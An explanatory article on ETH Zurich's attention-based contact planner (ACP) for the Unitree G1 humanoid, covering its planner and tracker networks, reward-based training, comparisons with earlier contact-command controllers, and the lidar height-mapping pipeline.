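# ACP: ETH Zurich's contact-planning controller for the Unitree G1 humanoid robot

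## What ACP is and how its parts fit together

ACP is a learned control system that lets the Unitree G1, a small humanoid robot from China, climb stairs, ladders and boxes, cross stepping stones and narrow beams, vault over low walls, crawl, sit down and get up after a fall. The system predicts where parts of the robot's body should touch the surroundings, then moves the joints to make those contacts. It repeats both steps fifty times a second. In *Humanoid Mobility via Attention-based Contacts*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) report an average success rate of 92.5% over eight simulated obstacle courses. They also demonstrated the skills on a real G1 but did not count successes there.

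### Publication and name

The paper appeared online on 22 October 2026. Seven of its ten authors work or worked at ETH Zurich's Robotic Systems Lab. Junzhe He, Kehan Wen and Chong Zhang contributed equally. They formulated the main ideas, trained the controllers and ran most of the experiments. Wen has since moved to the National University of Singapore. Zhang is also affiliated with the ETH AI Center, and Clemens Schwarke with NVIDIA. Siyuan Hu, Matthias Müller and Vladlen Koltun are at Apple. Koltun and Marco Hutter, the last author, secured the funding.

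Apple, Fourier Intelligence (a Chinese humanoid maker), a European Union project and Armasuisse W&T (the science and technology arm of the Swiss defence procurement office) helped fund the work. So did the ETH AI Center, ETH RobotX, the ETH Mobility Initiative and NCCR Automation, a Swiss research programme. Unitree helped with the hardware but is not listed as a funder. According to the acknowledgements, the findings do not reflect Apple's views or policies.

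Press reports followed within days. One was *Mensachtige robot van ETH Zürich klimt ladders en staat na een val* (2026), published by the Dutch technology news site WATTBA, which lists Interesting Engineering and Humanoids Daily as its sources. According to WATTBA, other scientists were still reviewing the study as of 26 October. (The article's picture of a robot climbing a ladder is AI-generated, not a photograph of the G1.) He and colleagues do not name a journal or announce a project page or code release. Anyone who wants to repeat the work would have to rebuild the system from the paper, though the supplement lists layer sizes, reward weights and training settings in some detail.

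In the paper, ACP stands for "attention-based contact planner", which is one component of the approach. WATTBA uses ACP for the whole approach, which also includes a tracker. The planner only outputs points in space, and the tracker moves the robot.

"Attention" is a neural-network operation that weights each input by its relevance to a query. Here the inputs are points on the terrain, and each query concerns one part of the body. *Attention-Based Map Encoding for Learning Generalized Legged Locomotion* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), from the same laboratory, used attention to help walking robots extract the useful part of a terrain map. In that earlier work, the weights tended to concentrate where the robot would soon put a foot, although the network had not been trained to identify footholds. The 2026 system makes this side effect an explicit output and extends it from feet to hands,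 elbows, knees and pelvis.

ACP uses two networks, a planner and a tracker, for every skill. The paper calls the system a "single generalist policy", and the press describes it as one learning system. Both descriptions are right in the sense that the robot doesn't switch between separate controllers for ladders and stairs. The two networks are small. The planner has 786,993 parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and the tracker has about 407,000, calculated from its layer sizes. A large language model has thousands of times as many. A third network, trained separately, cleans up the laser data before the other two receive it.

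### The robot

The G1 is about 1.3 metres tall and weighs about 35 kilograms. Unitree sells versions with 23 to 43 motorised joints, and the tracker commands 23. A Livox Mid-360 laser scanner in the head measures distances with pulses of light, producing a panoramic but rather sparse set of points. Other sensors measure the angle and speed of each joint, and the rotation and tilt of the body. Mapping, planning and control all run on a palm-sized onboard computer, an NVIDIA Jetson Orin NX, while the robot moves, with no external computer or camera.

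The G1 is shorter than a typical adult, so the obstacles are larger relative to its body than to an adult's. The ladders in the first training terrains have rungs 25 centimetres apart, equivalent to about 33 centimetres for an adult 1.75 metres tall. The walls for vaulting are half a metre high, more than a third of the robot's height.

### Learned control in outline

Each step a humanoid takes on uneven ground lands a little differently, and the robot's next movement has to adjust, so it cannot repeat a pre-programmed path as a factory robot arm can. Researchers therefore often use a policy, a neural network that turns sensor readings into commands many times a second.

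Researchers usually train such a policy with reinforcement learning (RL), a form of trial and error. The policy acts, a program scores the outcome with a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the network to make higher-scoring actions more likely. The researchers write the scoring rules. In the last stage of ACP's training, for example, the robot earns reward for moving towards a goal and for standing properly once it is there. It loses reward for high joint torques, jerky commands and, on some terrains, slipping feet, but none of these rules describes how to climb a box.

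Trial and error takes a huge number of trials, most of them bad, so He and colleagues trained the system in simulation. Their simulator, Isaac Lab, computes the physics of thousands of robots in parallel, and simulated falls don't damage hardware. But no simulation matches reality exactly, and a policy trained with only one friction value may fail on a floor with a different one. The ETH group therefore followed the usual practice of randomly varying friction, masses, delays and sensor noise during training, so that the policy has to work across a range of values.

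Even with all that practice, a robot may never discover a skill such as ladder climbing, because its hands and feet must move in a workable order before it earns any reward. Reference motions, which are recorded or generated whole-body movements fitted to the robot's proportions, help it learn such skills. Training begins with the contacts in these motions and ends on terrain for which no reference motion exists. ACP uses the motions only in training, so the finished robot has no library of movements to look up or replay.

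One of the policy's two sources of information is proprioception, which is what the robot senses of its own body. At each control step, it consists of 75 numbers: three for the speed of rotation, three for the direction of gravity relative to the body, and 23 each for the joint angles, joint speeds and previous commands. Both networks receive the last five steps, which cover a tenth of a second.

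ACP represents the surroundings with a height map, a grid seen from above that stores one surface height per cell. This format is compact and quick to process, but it cannot record the heights of both a table and the floor beneath it, because they occupy the same cells.

A contact is a touch that can carry force between a part of the body and the surroundings, such as a foot on a stair or a knee on the edge of a platform. ACP plans contacts for nine body parts: the two feet, knees, hands and elbows, and the pelvis.

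### One pass through the running system

Suppose that the G1 stands in front of a box and the user has set a goal on top of it.

The pass begins with a laser scan. The scanner takes ten scans a second, each with about 20,000 points. If the robot moves during a scan, the points come out slightly distorted. A program called DLIO combines the laser data with measurements of the body's motion to estimate where the robot is and correct the points.

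The mapping network then turns the corrected points into a height map, a grid of 3-centimetre cells, and merges it into a larger map that persists from scan to scan. This takes less than 30 milliseconds per scan. In the map, the box is now a patch of cells higher than the surrounding floor.

The planner and the tracker each use a height scan, a small grid of points around the robot spaced 10 centimetres apart, rather than the whole map. The planner's grid has 17 by 11 points and covers 1.6 by 1.0 metres; the tracker's has 9 by 7 and covers 0.8 by 0.6 metres. The planner's input therefore reaches only 80 centimetres ahead of the robot's centre. A box two metres away may already be in the map, but it does not affect the contact plan. The robot walks towards the goal until the box comes within range.

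The planner produces a contact plan from its height scan, recent proprioception and the goal. For each of the nine body parts, it estimates the probability of a new contact within the next 1.5 seconds and picks a point on the terrain for that contact. If the probability is above one half, the tracker receives the point. Otherwise it receives zeros for that body part, which mean that no contact is due. The plan contains nothing else, so it does not specify when within those 1.5 seconds the contact should happen or how the body part should get there.

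The planner expresses each point relative to the robot, in a frame that stays level and turns with the robot's heading. A box straight ahead therefore has the same coordinates whether the robot faces north or east.

The tracker takes in 468 numbers at each step. Of these, 375 are proprioception over five steps, 63 are terrain heights, 27 are the coordinates of the nine contact points, and the last three are the goal. It puts out 23 numbers, one per joint. The system multiplies each by 0.25 and adds it to the joint's default angle:

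$$q_{\text{target}} = q_{\text{default}} + 0.25\,a$$

Here $a$ is the tracker's output for that joint. An output of 1 sets the joint's target a quarter of a radian, about 14 degrees, away from the default posture.

These targets are still only angles, and something has to turn them into forces. That is the work of the joint-level control, a standard method known as PD control (proportional-derivative control), which runs 200 times a second. For each joint it computes a torque of the form

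$$\tau = k_p\,(q_{\text{target}} - q) - k_d\,\dot{q}$$

where $q$ is the present angle, $\dot{q}$ the present speed, and $k_p$ and $k_d$ are fixed gains. The first term pulls the joint towards its target like a spring, and the second brakes it like a damper. A useful consequence is that the joint gives way a little under load. If a hand meets the box slightly earlier than expected, the arm yields somewhat and the motors do not force it rigidly to the commanded angle.

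The controller runs 50 steps a second. Each laser scan is used for about five of those steps, and each set of joint targets for four rounds of joint-level control. The planner runs at every step, so it produces 75 plans in the 1.5 seconds that any one plan covers. Because the robot stores no long movement, it cannot fall behind one when a foot slips. The next plan starts from the body's new position a fiftieth of a second later.

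### One box, several goals

The goal has come up several times already, and its exact form explains a good deal of what the robot does. The user specifies a nearby target position and the direction in which the robot should end up facing. The networks receive this as three numbers, the goal command. Two give the horizontal direction of the target, and the third gives the turn that the robot still has to make. If $\mathbf{d}$ is the horizontal displacement to the target in metres, the direction part is

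$$\frac{\mathbf{d}}{\max(\lVert\mathbf{d}\rVert,\ 0.5)}$$

The command is an arrow of length one when the target is more than half a metre away, and it shrinks towards zero as the robot gets closer. The planner therefore receives the same command for goals two and four metres away in the same direction. The command also has no vertical component, so the planner can get information about the height of the box only from the terrain and the robot's own posture.

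He and colleagues show in simulation that this allows varied movements with one type of obstacle, a box. When the target is behind the robot and the required heading is still forward, the robot sits down on the box. When the target is in front, on top of a low box, it steps up. If the box is too high for a step, it climbs, using its hands for extra support. If the required heading is to the left or right, it turns its body and climbs sideways.

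Moving the target further back changes the behaviour again. If the target lies well across the top surface, the robot climbs up, crawls towards it and then stands. If it lies on the far side, the robot climbs up, crawls across and steps down. The goal arrow stays at full length while the robot is on top of the box, so the robot keeps going, and the planner chooses new contacts as new terrain comes into its height scan. The planner therefore does not need to work out the whole sequence at the start.

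The height at which the robot switches from stepping onto a box to climbing it results from training, not a programmed rule. The switch appears in the contact plan before the movement, with the plan placing a foot on top of the box for stepping and hands there for climbing.

The user or another program has to supply the goal. The system handles the ground directly around the robot and does not search for a route through a building. He and colleagues illustrate four composite terrains. A single goal was enough for two of them, but they set intermediate waypoints by hand for the other two, which were less structured.

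## Why the system plans contacts instead of whole movements

To turn a user's goal into angles for its motors, a robot can plan a complete movement in advance, specifying every joint's position at every moment, or plan nothing beyond the next motor command. He and colleagues chose a level in between, where the robot plans its contacts, mostly because other researchers had run into difficulties with the alternatives.

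### How the choices multiply

When a robot walks on flat ground, its feet alternate, so it only has to choose where to put each one. A robot that also uses its hands, knees and elbows has to choose which part of its body makes contact next, where and when, and what contact comes after that.

With nine body parts and 187 terrain points in its height scan, ACP's planner has 9 × 187 = 1,683 possible next contacts. A sequence of three contacts has 1,683³ possible combinations, or nearly 4.8 billion, even ignoring timing. Most are useless (an elbow can't reach a point behind the heel, for example), but the robot still has to rule them out.

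The choices also depend on one another. A hand on the edge of a box limits where the feet can go next and how far the body can lean. Tonneau, Del Prete and colleagues (2018), in *An efficient acyclic contact planner for multiped robots*, point out that no formula can tell whether a given contact brings the robot closer to its goal or into a dead end. ("Acyclic" means that the contacts follow no repeating pattern, unlike footsteps on flat ground.)

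This affected how robots moved at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a US competition for disaster-response robots that ended in 2015. According to Tonneau and colleagues, participants reported that the robots supported themselves with more than their feet only when getting out of a car. They climbed the stairs on two legs, which was less safe than also using the handrails.

### Searching for a sequence

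In the classical approach, a program searches by generating postures in which the robot touches its surroundings, checking them for balance and collisions, and linking the good ones into a sequence. This is slow partly because a randomly chosen posture almost never touches a surface exactly. The hand, for example, ends up above the table or inside it. The program therefore has to adjust each posture to make contact, which takes a lot of computation. Among the earlier planners that Tonneau and colleagues review, one needed about 15 minutes just to find a rough path for the body, and another needed up to several hours in tight surroundings.

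Their own planner first finds a path for the robot's trunk alone. The trunk must not hit anything, but some surface must be within reach of the limbs, a rule they summarise as "close, but not too close". The planner then chooses contacts limb by limb along this path. Each posture must be in static equilibrium, which means the robot could stop there without falling. If no suitable postures exist along the path, the planner discards it and tries another. A separate program fills in the movement between the postures.

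This reduced planning time to a few seconds for tasks such as crossing rubble or climbing stairs with a handrail, and a real HRP-2 humanoid carried out some of the plans. However, the method misses routes on which the robot can't pause safely, and it needs a complete geometric model of the surroundings. A robot that has to scan the ground as it walks doesn't have such a model.

In 2019, Lin, Ponton and colleagues, in *Efficient Humanoid Contact Planning using Learned Centroidal Dynamics Prediction*, tackled the equilibrium requirement. On a steep slope or across a wide gap, a robot may have to keep moving to stay upright. Their planner searches a graph in which each node is a set of foot and palm contacts, together with the position and speed of the robot's centre of mass. Each link adds, moves or removes one contact, at a cost of

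$$\Delta g = d + w_s + w_{\text{dyn}}\,d_{\text{dyn}}$$

where $d$ is the horizontal distance that the average position of the contacts travels, $w_s$ is a fixed charge per contact change, and $d_{\text{dyn}}$ measures how hard the change is to carry out without slipping or tipping. The weight $w_{\text{dyn}}$ sets how much this difficulty counts.

Computing $d_{\text{dyn}}$ exactly requires an optimisation that takes about 100 milliseconds, far too long for a search that examines thousands of links. Lin and colleagues trained neural networks to predict the result in about 0.1 milliseconds. Even with these networks, they gave the planner up to 30 seconds in each simulated test, and it kept improving its solutions during that time. They also simplified the physics by modelling only the centre of mass and the overall momentum, assuming that the motors are always strong enough, and giving every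 contact change a fixed duration.

A plan that takes several seconds to compute can be out of date as soon as a foot slips. But search can give warning of failure, which learned controllers can't. In *WoCoCo*, a study of humanoids that learn to carry out prescribed contacts, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that a model-based planner can report that it has found no solution. They had no comparable warning of when their own learned controller would fail.

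### Learning from rewards and from recordings

RL without reference motions involves no explicit planning. The policy reacts to the terrain, using the kinds of contact that earned reward in simulation. He et al. credit this approach with much of the recent progress on rough ground, stepping stones and obstacle courses, mostly by robots that use only their feet. For whole-body skills, the reward has to get the robot to use the right body parts in the right places and order, without specifying any of these directly. Small changes in the reward can then produce completely different behaviour.

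WoCoCo shows how a policy can do well by its rewards without completing the task. Zhang and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to jump between stones while holding its arms in a given posture, and it failed to cross the stones under three altered versions of the reward. When they rewarded contacts only if all of them were right, the robot stood still and held the posture. When they removed the bonus for the number of stones reached, it learned to miss the required contact, because staying where it was earned reward and the next jump risked a fall. With a different bonus for exploring new states, it learned to lean dangerously far back.

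Imitation removes most of this guesswork. In DeepMimic (2018), a method for physically simulated animated characters, the policy earns reward for following a recorded movement, so it only has to reproduce a climb without falling rather than discover how to climb. He and colleagues note that DeepMimic and its successors produce natural, well-coordinated movement because they follow recordings. The difficulty comes when the robot meets a place for which it has no recording. A recorded climb onto a 40-centimetre box puts the hands at 40 centimetres, so on a 60-centimetre box they would hit the side. Someone or something must first supply a new reference movement.

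A tracking error of a few centimetres that is harmless in the air can make a robot miss a contact its task depends on. *ContactMimic* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) compares its own policy with BeyondMimic, a 2025 method that follows the positions of points on the body. In a simulated whiteboard-wiping task, both kept the body within about 4 centimetres of the reference on average, but BeyondMimic's hand hardly ever touched the board. In a box-lifting task, BeyondMimic moved the box 3 centimetres, while ContactMimic moved it 49. The two did about equally well at placing a foot on a chair.

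Another group of systems plans a movement for the current terrain and has a learned policy follow it. Junzhe He and colleagues cite Deep Tracking Control (2024), which He and Marco Hutter co-wrote. In that system, a model-based planner computes a physically feasible motion and RL adds robustness. The robot can then handle new terrain, but the planner's computing time, simplifications and failures limit it. Zhang and colleagues list the system among foothold controllers that need heavy tuning for particular scenarios. More recent hybrids, including MGMT from the same laboratory, replace the planner with a learned motion generator. The generator still has to predict the whole body's movement, and an error of a few centimetres can put a foot beside a stepping stone instead of on it.

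### What a contact leaves open

He and colleagues argue that the essential part of a reference motion is where the body meets its surroundings. If a ladder rung is 5 centimetres higher, the hand has to go 5 centimetres higher too, but the elbow can take many different paths on the way. In their own example, a hand on top of a ledge fixes one important fact about the climb and leaves the arms, torso and legs free to adapt.

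A contact plan is also much smaller than a movement. In ACP's training data, one moment of a reference motion takes 52 numbers, six for the speed and rotation of the body and 46 for the angles and speeds of the joints. At 50 steps a second, 1.5 seconds of movement takes 3,900 numbers, though many are redundant. A contact plan for the same period has nine points, or 27 coordinates. A planner therefore has less to predict, and its capacity can go toward getting those few points exactly right.

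He and colleagues tested whether contacts alone are enough. They trained one tracker that received only contacts from the reference motions and another that also received the 52 numbers. On simulated terrain that matched the references, the contacts-only tracker succeeded in at least 98.5% of attempts in every category. Adding the 52 numbers brought no consistent improvement.

This is good evidence that contacts are enough as a command, but weaker evidence that the rest of the movement doesn't matter, because both trackers earned reward during training for copying the full reference motions. The contacts-only tracker had already learned how a body usually gets from one rung to the next, so at test time the contacts only had to specify which rungs to use. The test also used familiar terrain and contacts from recordings that were known to work, so a planner's mistakes could not affect the result.

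The paper also bases an argument on human walking. Matthis, Yates and Hayhoe (2018) recorded the gaze and body movements of people walking over natural outdoor terrain. According to He and colleagues, the walkers changed where they looked depending on the difficulty of the ground, but kept looking a consistent amount of time ahead. They seemed to be gathering information for footholds they would soon need. ACP's planner similarly uses a fixed 1.5-second horizon.

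The study of human walking makes the design plausible, but the tracker test is much more direct evidence. The study did not cover when people use a hand or a knee. People look for footholds in advance, but their brains may also plan the rest of the movement.

### Controllers that already took contacts as commands

Systems before ACP also specified what a robot should touch. They differ in how much else they specify and who has to write the instructions.

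In WoCoCo, the command is a sequence of stages. Each stage specifies which hands or feet should touch which places, and may add another goal, such as an arm posture or a destination for a box. Chong Zhang, later one of ACP's three lead authors, developed it at Carnegie Mellon University with Wenli Xiao and others. They defined the stages by hand and trained a separate policy for each task, without any reference motions. To guide learning, they replaced the all-or-nothing reward with a graded one:

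$$r_{\text{con}} = n_{\text{corr}} - n_{\text{con}}\,n_{\text{wrong}} + 2\,n_{\text{con}}^2\,F_{\text{con}}F_{\text{task}}$$

Here $n_{\text{corr}}$ and $n_{\text{wrong}}$ count the limbs whose contact state is right and wrong, and $n_{\text{con}}$ is the number of limbs involved. $F_{\text{con}}$ and $F_{\text{task}}$ are 1 if the robot has met the contact goal and the additional goal, and 0 otherwise. In the jumping task, with two feet, one right and one wrong give 1 − 2 = −1. Two correct feet and the correct arm posture give 2 + 8 = 10. (The penalty for wrong contacts does not apply in the first stage, when the robot may start in the wrong position through no fault of the policy.)

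A real humanoid jumped, carried a box, danced with claps and foot taps, and moved sideways along a wall with its hands on it. These demonstrations were more modest than the simulated ones. The robot made one or two jumps in a row, always on both feet, and the "cliff" was a board that a person held up. The system relied on external motion capture, and a sensor or a human observer had to confirm the contacts before the next stage began.

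Omar and Khadiv (2025), in *Learning to Act Through Contact*, added precise timing. For each foot or hand, their policy receives the next two contact locations, signals for whether the limb should be touching, and the time left for the current command. It earns reward for staying clear of the surface, then for approaching the target, then for holding the contact. For handling objects, the command also includes the object's desired position and orientation. Omar and Khadiv specified all of this in advance. (ACP leaves the exact moment open.)

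They trained one simulated four-legged robot to follow contacts and another to follow speed commands, both only forwards and backwards. The contact-trained robot could also walk sideways, while the other hardly moved when commanded to do so. For the contact policy, a sideways step was just another foot placement, but the speed policy had not been trained on sideways commands. In the trained direction, the speed policy was slightly more accurate at speeds above those used in training. A real four-legged robot also crossed a gap by placing its feet on the wood on either side, but the humanoid results come from simulation.

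Three systems from 2026 keep body movement in the command and add contacts as yes-or-no signals. *SceneBot* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines a full reference motion with labels that specify whether each wrist, each foot and the pelvis should touch the terrain or an object. The labels don't include target points because the reference motion already determines where each limb goes. A program infers the labels from recorded human movement, for example from a hand that slows down and stays put, and then builds simulated steps and boxes to fit.

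In simulated tests with 20 new motions per category, SceneBot succeeded in 100% of terrain tasks and 95% of object tasks. A version trained without labels succeeded in 60% of terrain tasks and no object tasks. When Chen and colleagues switched off the labels for the test, the policy trained with them still succeeded in 85% of terrain tasks, so much of the labels' benefit on terrain seems to come from making the skill easier to learn. A real G1 completed eight of ten trials with movements such as picking up a box and stepping onto a stage, but it needed a reference motion each time. A controller that chooses its own interactions remains future work.

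*OmniContact* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reduces the reference to targets for the wrists, torso and ankles, plus four contact signals, at selected moments up to a second ahead. A planner with hand-written rules generates these targets and signals. For carrying a box, the rules cover approaching, grasping, lifting, walking and releasing, in that order. The planner adapts the positions to the box's size and location, and makes a new plan if the box falls.

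Yu and colleagues provide the clearest measurement of how much contact signals can help. In simulation, the policy completed 98.7% of box-carrying tasks with them and 11.5% without, given the same body targets. Adding the object's planned path to the command lowered success to 22.5%, and adding joint angles as well lowered it to zero. They conclude that such detailed commands constrain the policy too much. This supports leaving most of the movement free, although part of the effect may be specific to a planner whose movements come from simple rules and are hard to follow exactly. On a real G1, the system used motion capture to locate both the robot and the object.

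ContactMimic lets the user switch the contact signal on or off. The policy follows points on the body from a recorded motion and receives a separate label for each body part that could touch something. Posture and contact are correlated in ordinary recordings. For example, people who lower themselves to the height of a chair usually sit on it, so a policy can guess the contact from the posture and ignore the label. Li and colleagues broke this correlation by training on altered copies of the recordings, in which they reversed the labels, removed the object or moved the body's path away from it.

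The ETH Zurich team tested five motions on a real G1, using a separate policy for each. The robot did what the contact label required in 33 of 35 trials with the label switched on and in 34 of 35 with it switched off. It could wipe a board or move its hand just above the surface, and it could sit on a chair or squat at the same height.

In all five systems, the researchers, a human recording or a set of rules supply the contacts to the learned policy. ACP instead predicts them from the terrain. Learned contact planners already existed, and Omar and Khadiv name two that could supply commands for their policy. ACP adds a planner for a humanoid's whole body that works with a tracker trained on its predictions. This planner does the job that classical planners did by search, but it does not explicitly check balance. It predicts contacts based on what worked in earlier runs, and the tracker has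 to make the plan work.

### When the contacts are the same

He and colleagues give a counterexample to their own argument. A vertical jump and a backflip have practically identical contact sequences, because in both movements the feet leave the ground and land again in roughly the same place. But the body stays upright in the jump and turns over completely in the backflip. With the same goal and the same flat ground, ACP's tracker would receive the same command for both. If the training data contained both movements, the tracker would get conflicting training signals at take-off.

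This matters little for getting onto a box, because a somersault wouldn't help. But the problem also affects ordinary movements. A person can walk under a low bar with the same footsteps they would use on open ground, changing only the bend of their back. Contacts describe a movement well when the hard part is finding support, but less well when the hard part is getting the body through the space between supports, or when the user cares how the robot moves.

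The earlier controllers avoid this ambiguity by taking instructions beyond contacts. WoCoCo gave its jumping robot a separate arm posture because the foot contacts could not determine one. SceneBot, OmniContact and ContactMimic all keep some description of the body's path. ContactMimic also shows the opposite ambiguity, since sitting and squatting share a posture and differ only in the contact. Neither contacts nor body movement can fully replace the other as a description, and something has to supply each additional instruction. For ACP, He and colleagues suggest an extra input that names the intended task, which would specify whether to jump or flip without giving the tracker a full movement to follow.

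## How the robot maps the ground, steps and ladder rungs

ACP builds its map from a single laser scanner and a running estimate of the robot's own movement, and either can be off by a few centimetres. If a ladder rung is missing from the map, the planner can't choose it as a handhold, and if the rung is mapped 5 centimetres out of place, the hand may miss it.

### What the scanner covers

Livox, the scanner's manufacturer, gives the distance error (one standard deviation) as at most 2 centimetres at a range of 10 metres and 3 centimetres at 20 centimetres. The scanner covers a full circle horizontally and 59 degrees vertically, so the 20,000 points of a single scan come to about one per square degree. At a distance of 2 metres, neighbouring points are about 3.5 centimetres apart, so one scan may put a single row of points on a rung or miss part of it. Livox also warns that the scanner may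 fail to detect very thin or poorly reflecting objects less than a metre away, and a climbing robot's next rungs are within that distance.

The G1 carries the scanner upside down in its head. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) models the real G1's scanner with a view from 52 degrees below the horizontal to 7 degrees above it. The robot's head and body block part of this view, according to *ASENA* (2026), a paper on robot navigation.

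If the scanner is 1.2 metres above a level floor, its steepest ray, 52° below horizontal, reaches the floor 1.2 / tan 52° ≈ 0.94 metres away. The planner only uses terrain up to 0.8 metres ahead, so while the robot stands upright on flat ground, the planner's floor heights have to come from earlier scans. Raised surfaces stay in view at closer range. The top of a half-metre box remains visible until it is about 0.55 metres away.

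The full-circle view helps when the robot backs up to a box to sit down. In real-world tests of *UniPoint* (2026), another humanoid controller, a comparison system with a forward-facing scanner could not cross complex terrain backwards because its map did not cover the area behind the robot.

### Correcting for the robot's movement

One scan takes a tenth of a second. If the head turns at 60 degrees a second, it turns 6 degrees during the scan, which displaces a point 2 metres away by 21 centimetres. DLIO corrects this with readings from an inertial sensor, which measures acceleration and rotation. Chen, Nemiroff and Lopez (2022), in *Direct LiDAR-Inertial Odometry*, describe a correction in two steps. The program first adds up the inertial readings to get a coarse path for the scan. It then calculates where the scanner was when it measured each individual point:

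$$p(t) = p_0 + v_0 t + \tfrac{1}{2} a_0 t^2 + \tfrac{1}{6} j t^3$$

Here $p_0$, $v_0$ and $a_0$ are the position, velocity and acceleration at the last inertial reading, $j$ is the rate of change of acceleration, and $t$ is the time since that reading. A similar formula gives the orientation. Since each point needs only its own time, the computer can correct many points in parallel.

DLIO then shifts and turns the corrected scan until it best fits the points collected earlier. It uses this fit to update the robot's estimated position, orientation and velocity, and starts the next correction from those estimates.

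The G1's unpowered neck lets its head move during vigorous motion, which makes the position estimate worse. *Learning Whole-Body Humanoid Locomotion via Motion Generation and Motion Tracking* (2026), the paper that introduced MGMT, reports this problem with the same scanner and DLIO. MGMT's developers compensated by comparing the inertial sensors in the head and torso. He and colleagues describe no such correction for ACP, but they train its networks with faulty position estimates. In simulation, the estimate arrives 50 to 100 milliseconds late and drifts by up to 5 centimetres both horizontally and vertically. At a walking speed of half a metre a second, a 100-millisecond delay alone shifts the mapped terrain by 5 centimetres.

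### From laser points to heights

The next stage adapts the mapping method of AME-2, an earlier controller from the same laboratory for a four-legged and a two-legged robot with depth cameras. Zhang, Klemm and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *Agile and Generalized Legged Locomotion via Attention-Based Neural Map Encoding*. They sort the points from each camera image into a grid by horizontal position and keep the highest point in each cell, which they consider the most relevant for locomotion. ACP does the same with laser points. Its grid extends 3 metres in front of and behind the scanner and 1.5 metres to each side, in cells of 3 centimetres. The grid has 200 × 100 = 20,000 cells, as many as there are points in a scan, but many points land outside the grid or share a cell, so a single scan leaves much of it empty.

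In AME-2, a small neural network then estimates a height and an uncertainty for every cell, and can replace a measured height with its own estimate. This suits a depth camera, which covers a roughly fixed area. The laser scanner's points are sparser and spread all around the robot, so He and colleagues restricted the network to three choices per cell:

- keep the measured height;
- use the average height of the neighbouring cells;
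- leave the cell empty.

The network therefore cannot add a surface that no nearby measurement supports. Zhang and colleagues also tested an alternative network that reconstructed the terrain from memory. As the robot crossed separate footholds towards a high platform, this network predicted continuous flat ground under its feet, and the robot misstepped. A conventional mapping program instead left gaps in the map where the scanner's view was blocked, and the robot failed to climb a box.

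ACP's network gives each choice a score, and the highest score decides. The scores also provide an uncertainty estimate. He and colleagues treat them as probabilities and measure how much the choices disagree. They give no formula, but they state the uncertainty in metres, which would fit a standard deviation. Leaving aside the empty option, that would be

$$\sigma = |h_{\text{measured}} - h_{\text{average}}|\,\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

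where $p$ is the probability of keeping the measured height. Suppose that a cell has a reading of 1 metre and its neighbours average 0.4 metres. If $p$ is 0.95, the uncertainty is 13 centimetres, and if $p$ is 0.8, it is 24 centimetres. On a flat floor the two heights are almost the same, so the uncertainty is small whichever option the network prefers.

The network learned this from synthetic scenes. Zhang and colleagues used four kinds: the terrains on which their robots practised, stacked boxes, random uneven surfaces and floating boxes. A program computed the true heights from random viewpoints, then added noise, removed points and hid parts of the scene. Training on these scenes helped even though a robot could not cross many of them. On unfamiliar terrain, the network's average error score was 0.046 after training on all four kinds and 0.088 after training on the practice terrains alone.

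For ACP, He and colleagues added overhanging bars and ladders leaning against boxes. They computed the correct choice for each cell from the true heights and the noisy grid, and trained the network to pick it.

They also simulated a fault that particularly affects thin objects. A laser beam widens with distance, so at the edge of a rung, part of the beam can hit the rung while the rest hits something further away. The scanner may then report a distance in between, which creates a false point in mid-air. Ongan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning Agile Perceptive Traversal of Sparse 3D Structures for Humanoids* that this was the main distortion in a different laser scanner, and imitated it by mixing the near and far distances at some edges. With a rung 1 metre away and a wall at 1.5 metres, an equal mix gives a false point at 1.25 metres.

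### Keeping rungs in the map

Each scan produces a local map, which the system merges into a larger, lasting one. Averaging old and new heights would be a poor method here, because the average of a rung and the floor is a height at which there is nothing. AME-2 instead keeps either the old height or the new one, chosen at random with odds that depend on their uncertainties. The new height wins with probability

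$$p_{\text{win}} = \frac{1/\hat\sigma_{\text{new}}^2}{1/\hat\sigma_{\text{new}}^2 + 1/\sigma_{\text{old}}^2}, \qquad \hat\sigma_{\text{new}}^2 = \max\left(\sigma_{\text{new}}^2,\ \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma_{\text{old}}^2\right)$$

The second formula limits how much confidence a single reading can add, so the new height never has more than a two-thirds chance of replacing the old one. One confident but wrong reading may therefore fail to replace a good height, while a real change in the terrain soon appears in the map. The system also ignores a new reading that is much less certain than the old one, unless its uncertainty is below 20 centimetres.

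This is a problem for ladders because a robot may detect a rung from 2 metres away, then walk closer and get readings only from the floor beneath the rung. If the rung and floor readings are equally certain, each new reading has a one-half chance of removing the rung from the map. After ten readings, which could take as little as a second, the chance that the rung is still in the map is 1 in 1,024.

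He and colleagues therefore made the system discard a new height if it is more than 15 centimetres lower than the cell's existing height and the existing height has an uncertainty below 15 centimetres. This rule does not apply to readings taken at a shallow angle, where the line from the scanner to the new point slopes down by less than 40 degrees.

With the scanner 1.2 metres above the floor, a 40-degree slope reaches the floor 1.43 metres away. The rule would treat a rung at a height of 1 metre as follows:

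| Uncertainty of the rung's height | New reading | Downward angle | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cm | Floor, 1.0 m away | 50° | Discarded; the rung stays |
| 5 cm | Floor, 2.1 m away | 30° | May replace the rung |
| 5 cm | Surface at 0.9 m | 50° | May replace the rung's height |
| 20 cm | Floor, 1.0 m away | 50° | May replace the rung |

The paper does not explain the exception. A plausible reason is that, from further away, the scanner would probably also have hit the rung if it were still there, and the map would have used the highest point in the cell.

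The rule applies to any drop of more than 15 centimetres, whether or not there is a ladder. If somebody removes a box next to the robot, the box may stay in the map until the robot scans the spot from further away. A false high point could persist in the same way if the network gave it high confidence. The paper reports that the mapping worked on all the terrains tested, but gives no measurements of its accuracy. The simulated tests ran without sensor noise, so their success rates are weak evidence about the mapping. The real robot's ladder climbs are better evidence, although a perception failure caused one of the falls shown.

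After merging, the system fills the uncertain areas with the lowest height nearby and smooths the result with a median filter. AME-2 passed the uncertainty to its controller, which improved the controller's performance on unfamiliar terrain. ACP's planner and tracker receive only the terrain heights, without the uncertainty. He and colleagues consider this acceptable because a scanner in the head has fewer blind spots than the lower-mounted cameras on the earlier robots.

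### Computing time and the coarser grid

The mapping runs on the CPU of the onboard Jetson Orin NX and takes 30 milliseconds per scan, so it finishes well before the next scan arrives. AME-2's version took only about 5 milliseconds on a laptop-class processor, but its largest local grid had 1,581 cells, compared with 20,000 in ACP.

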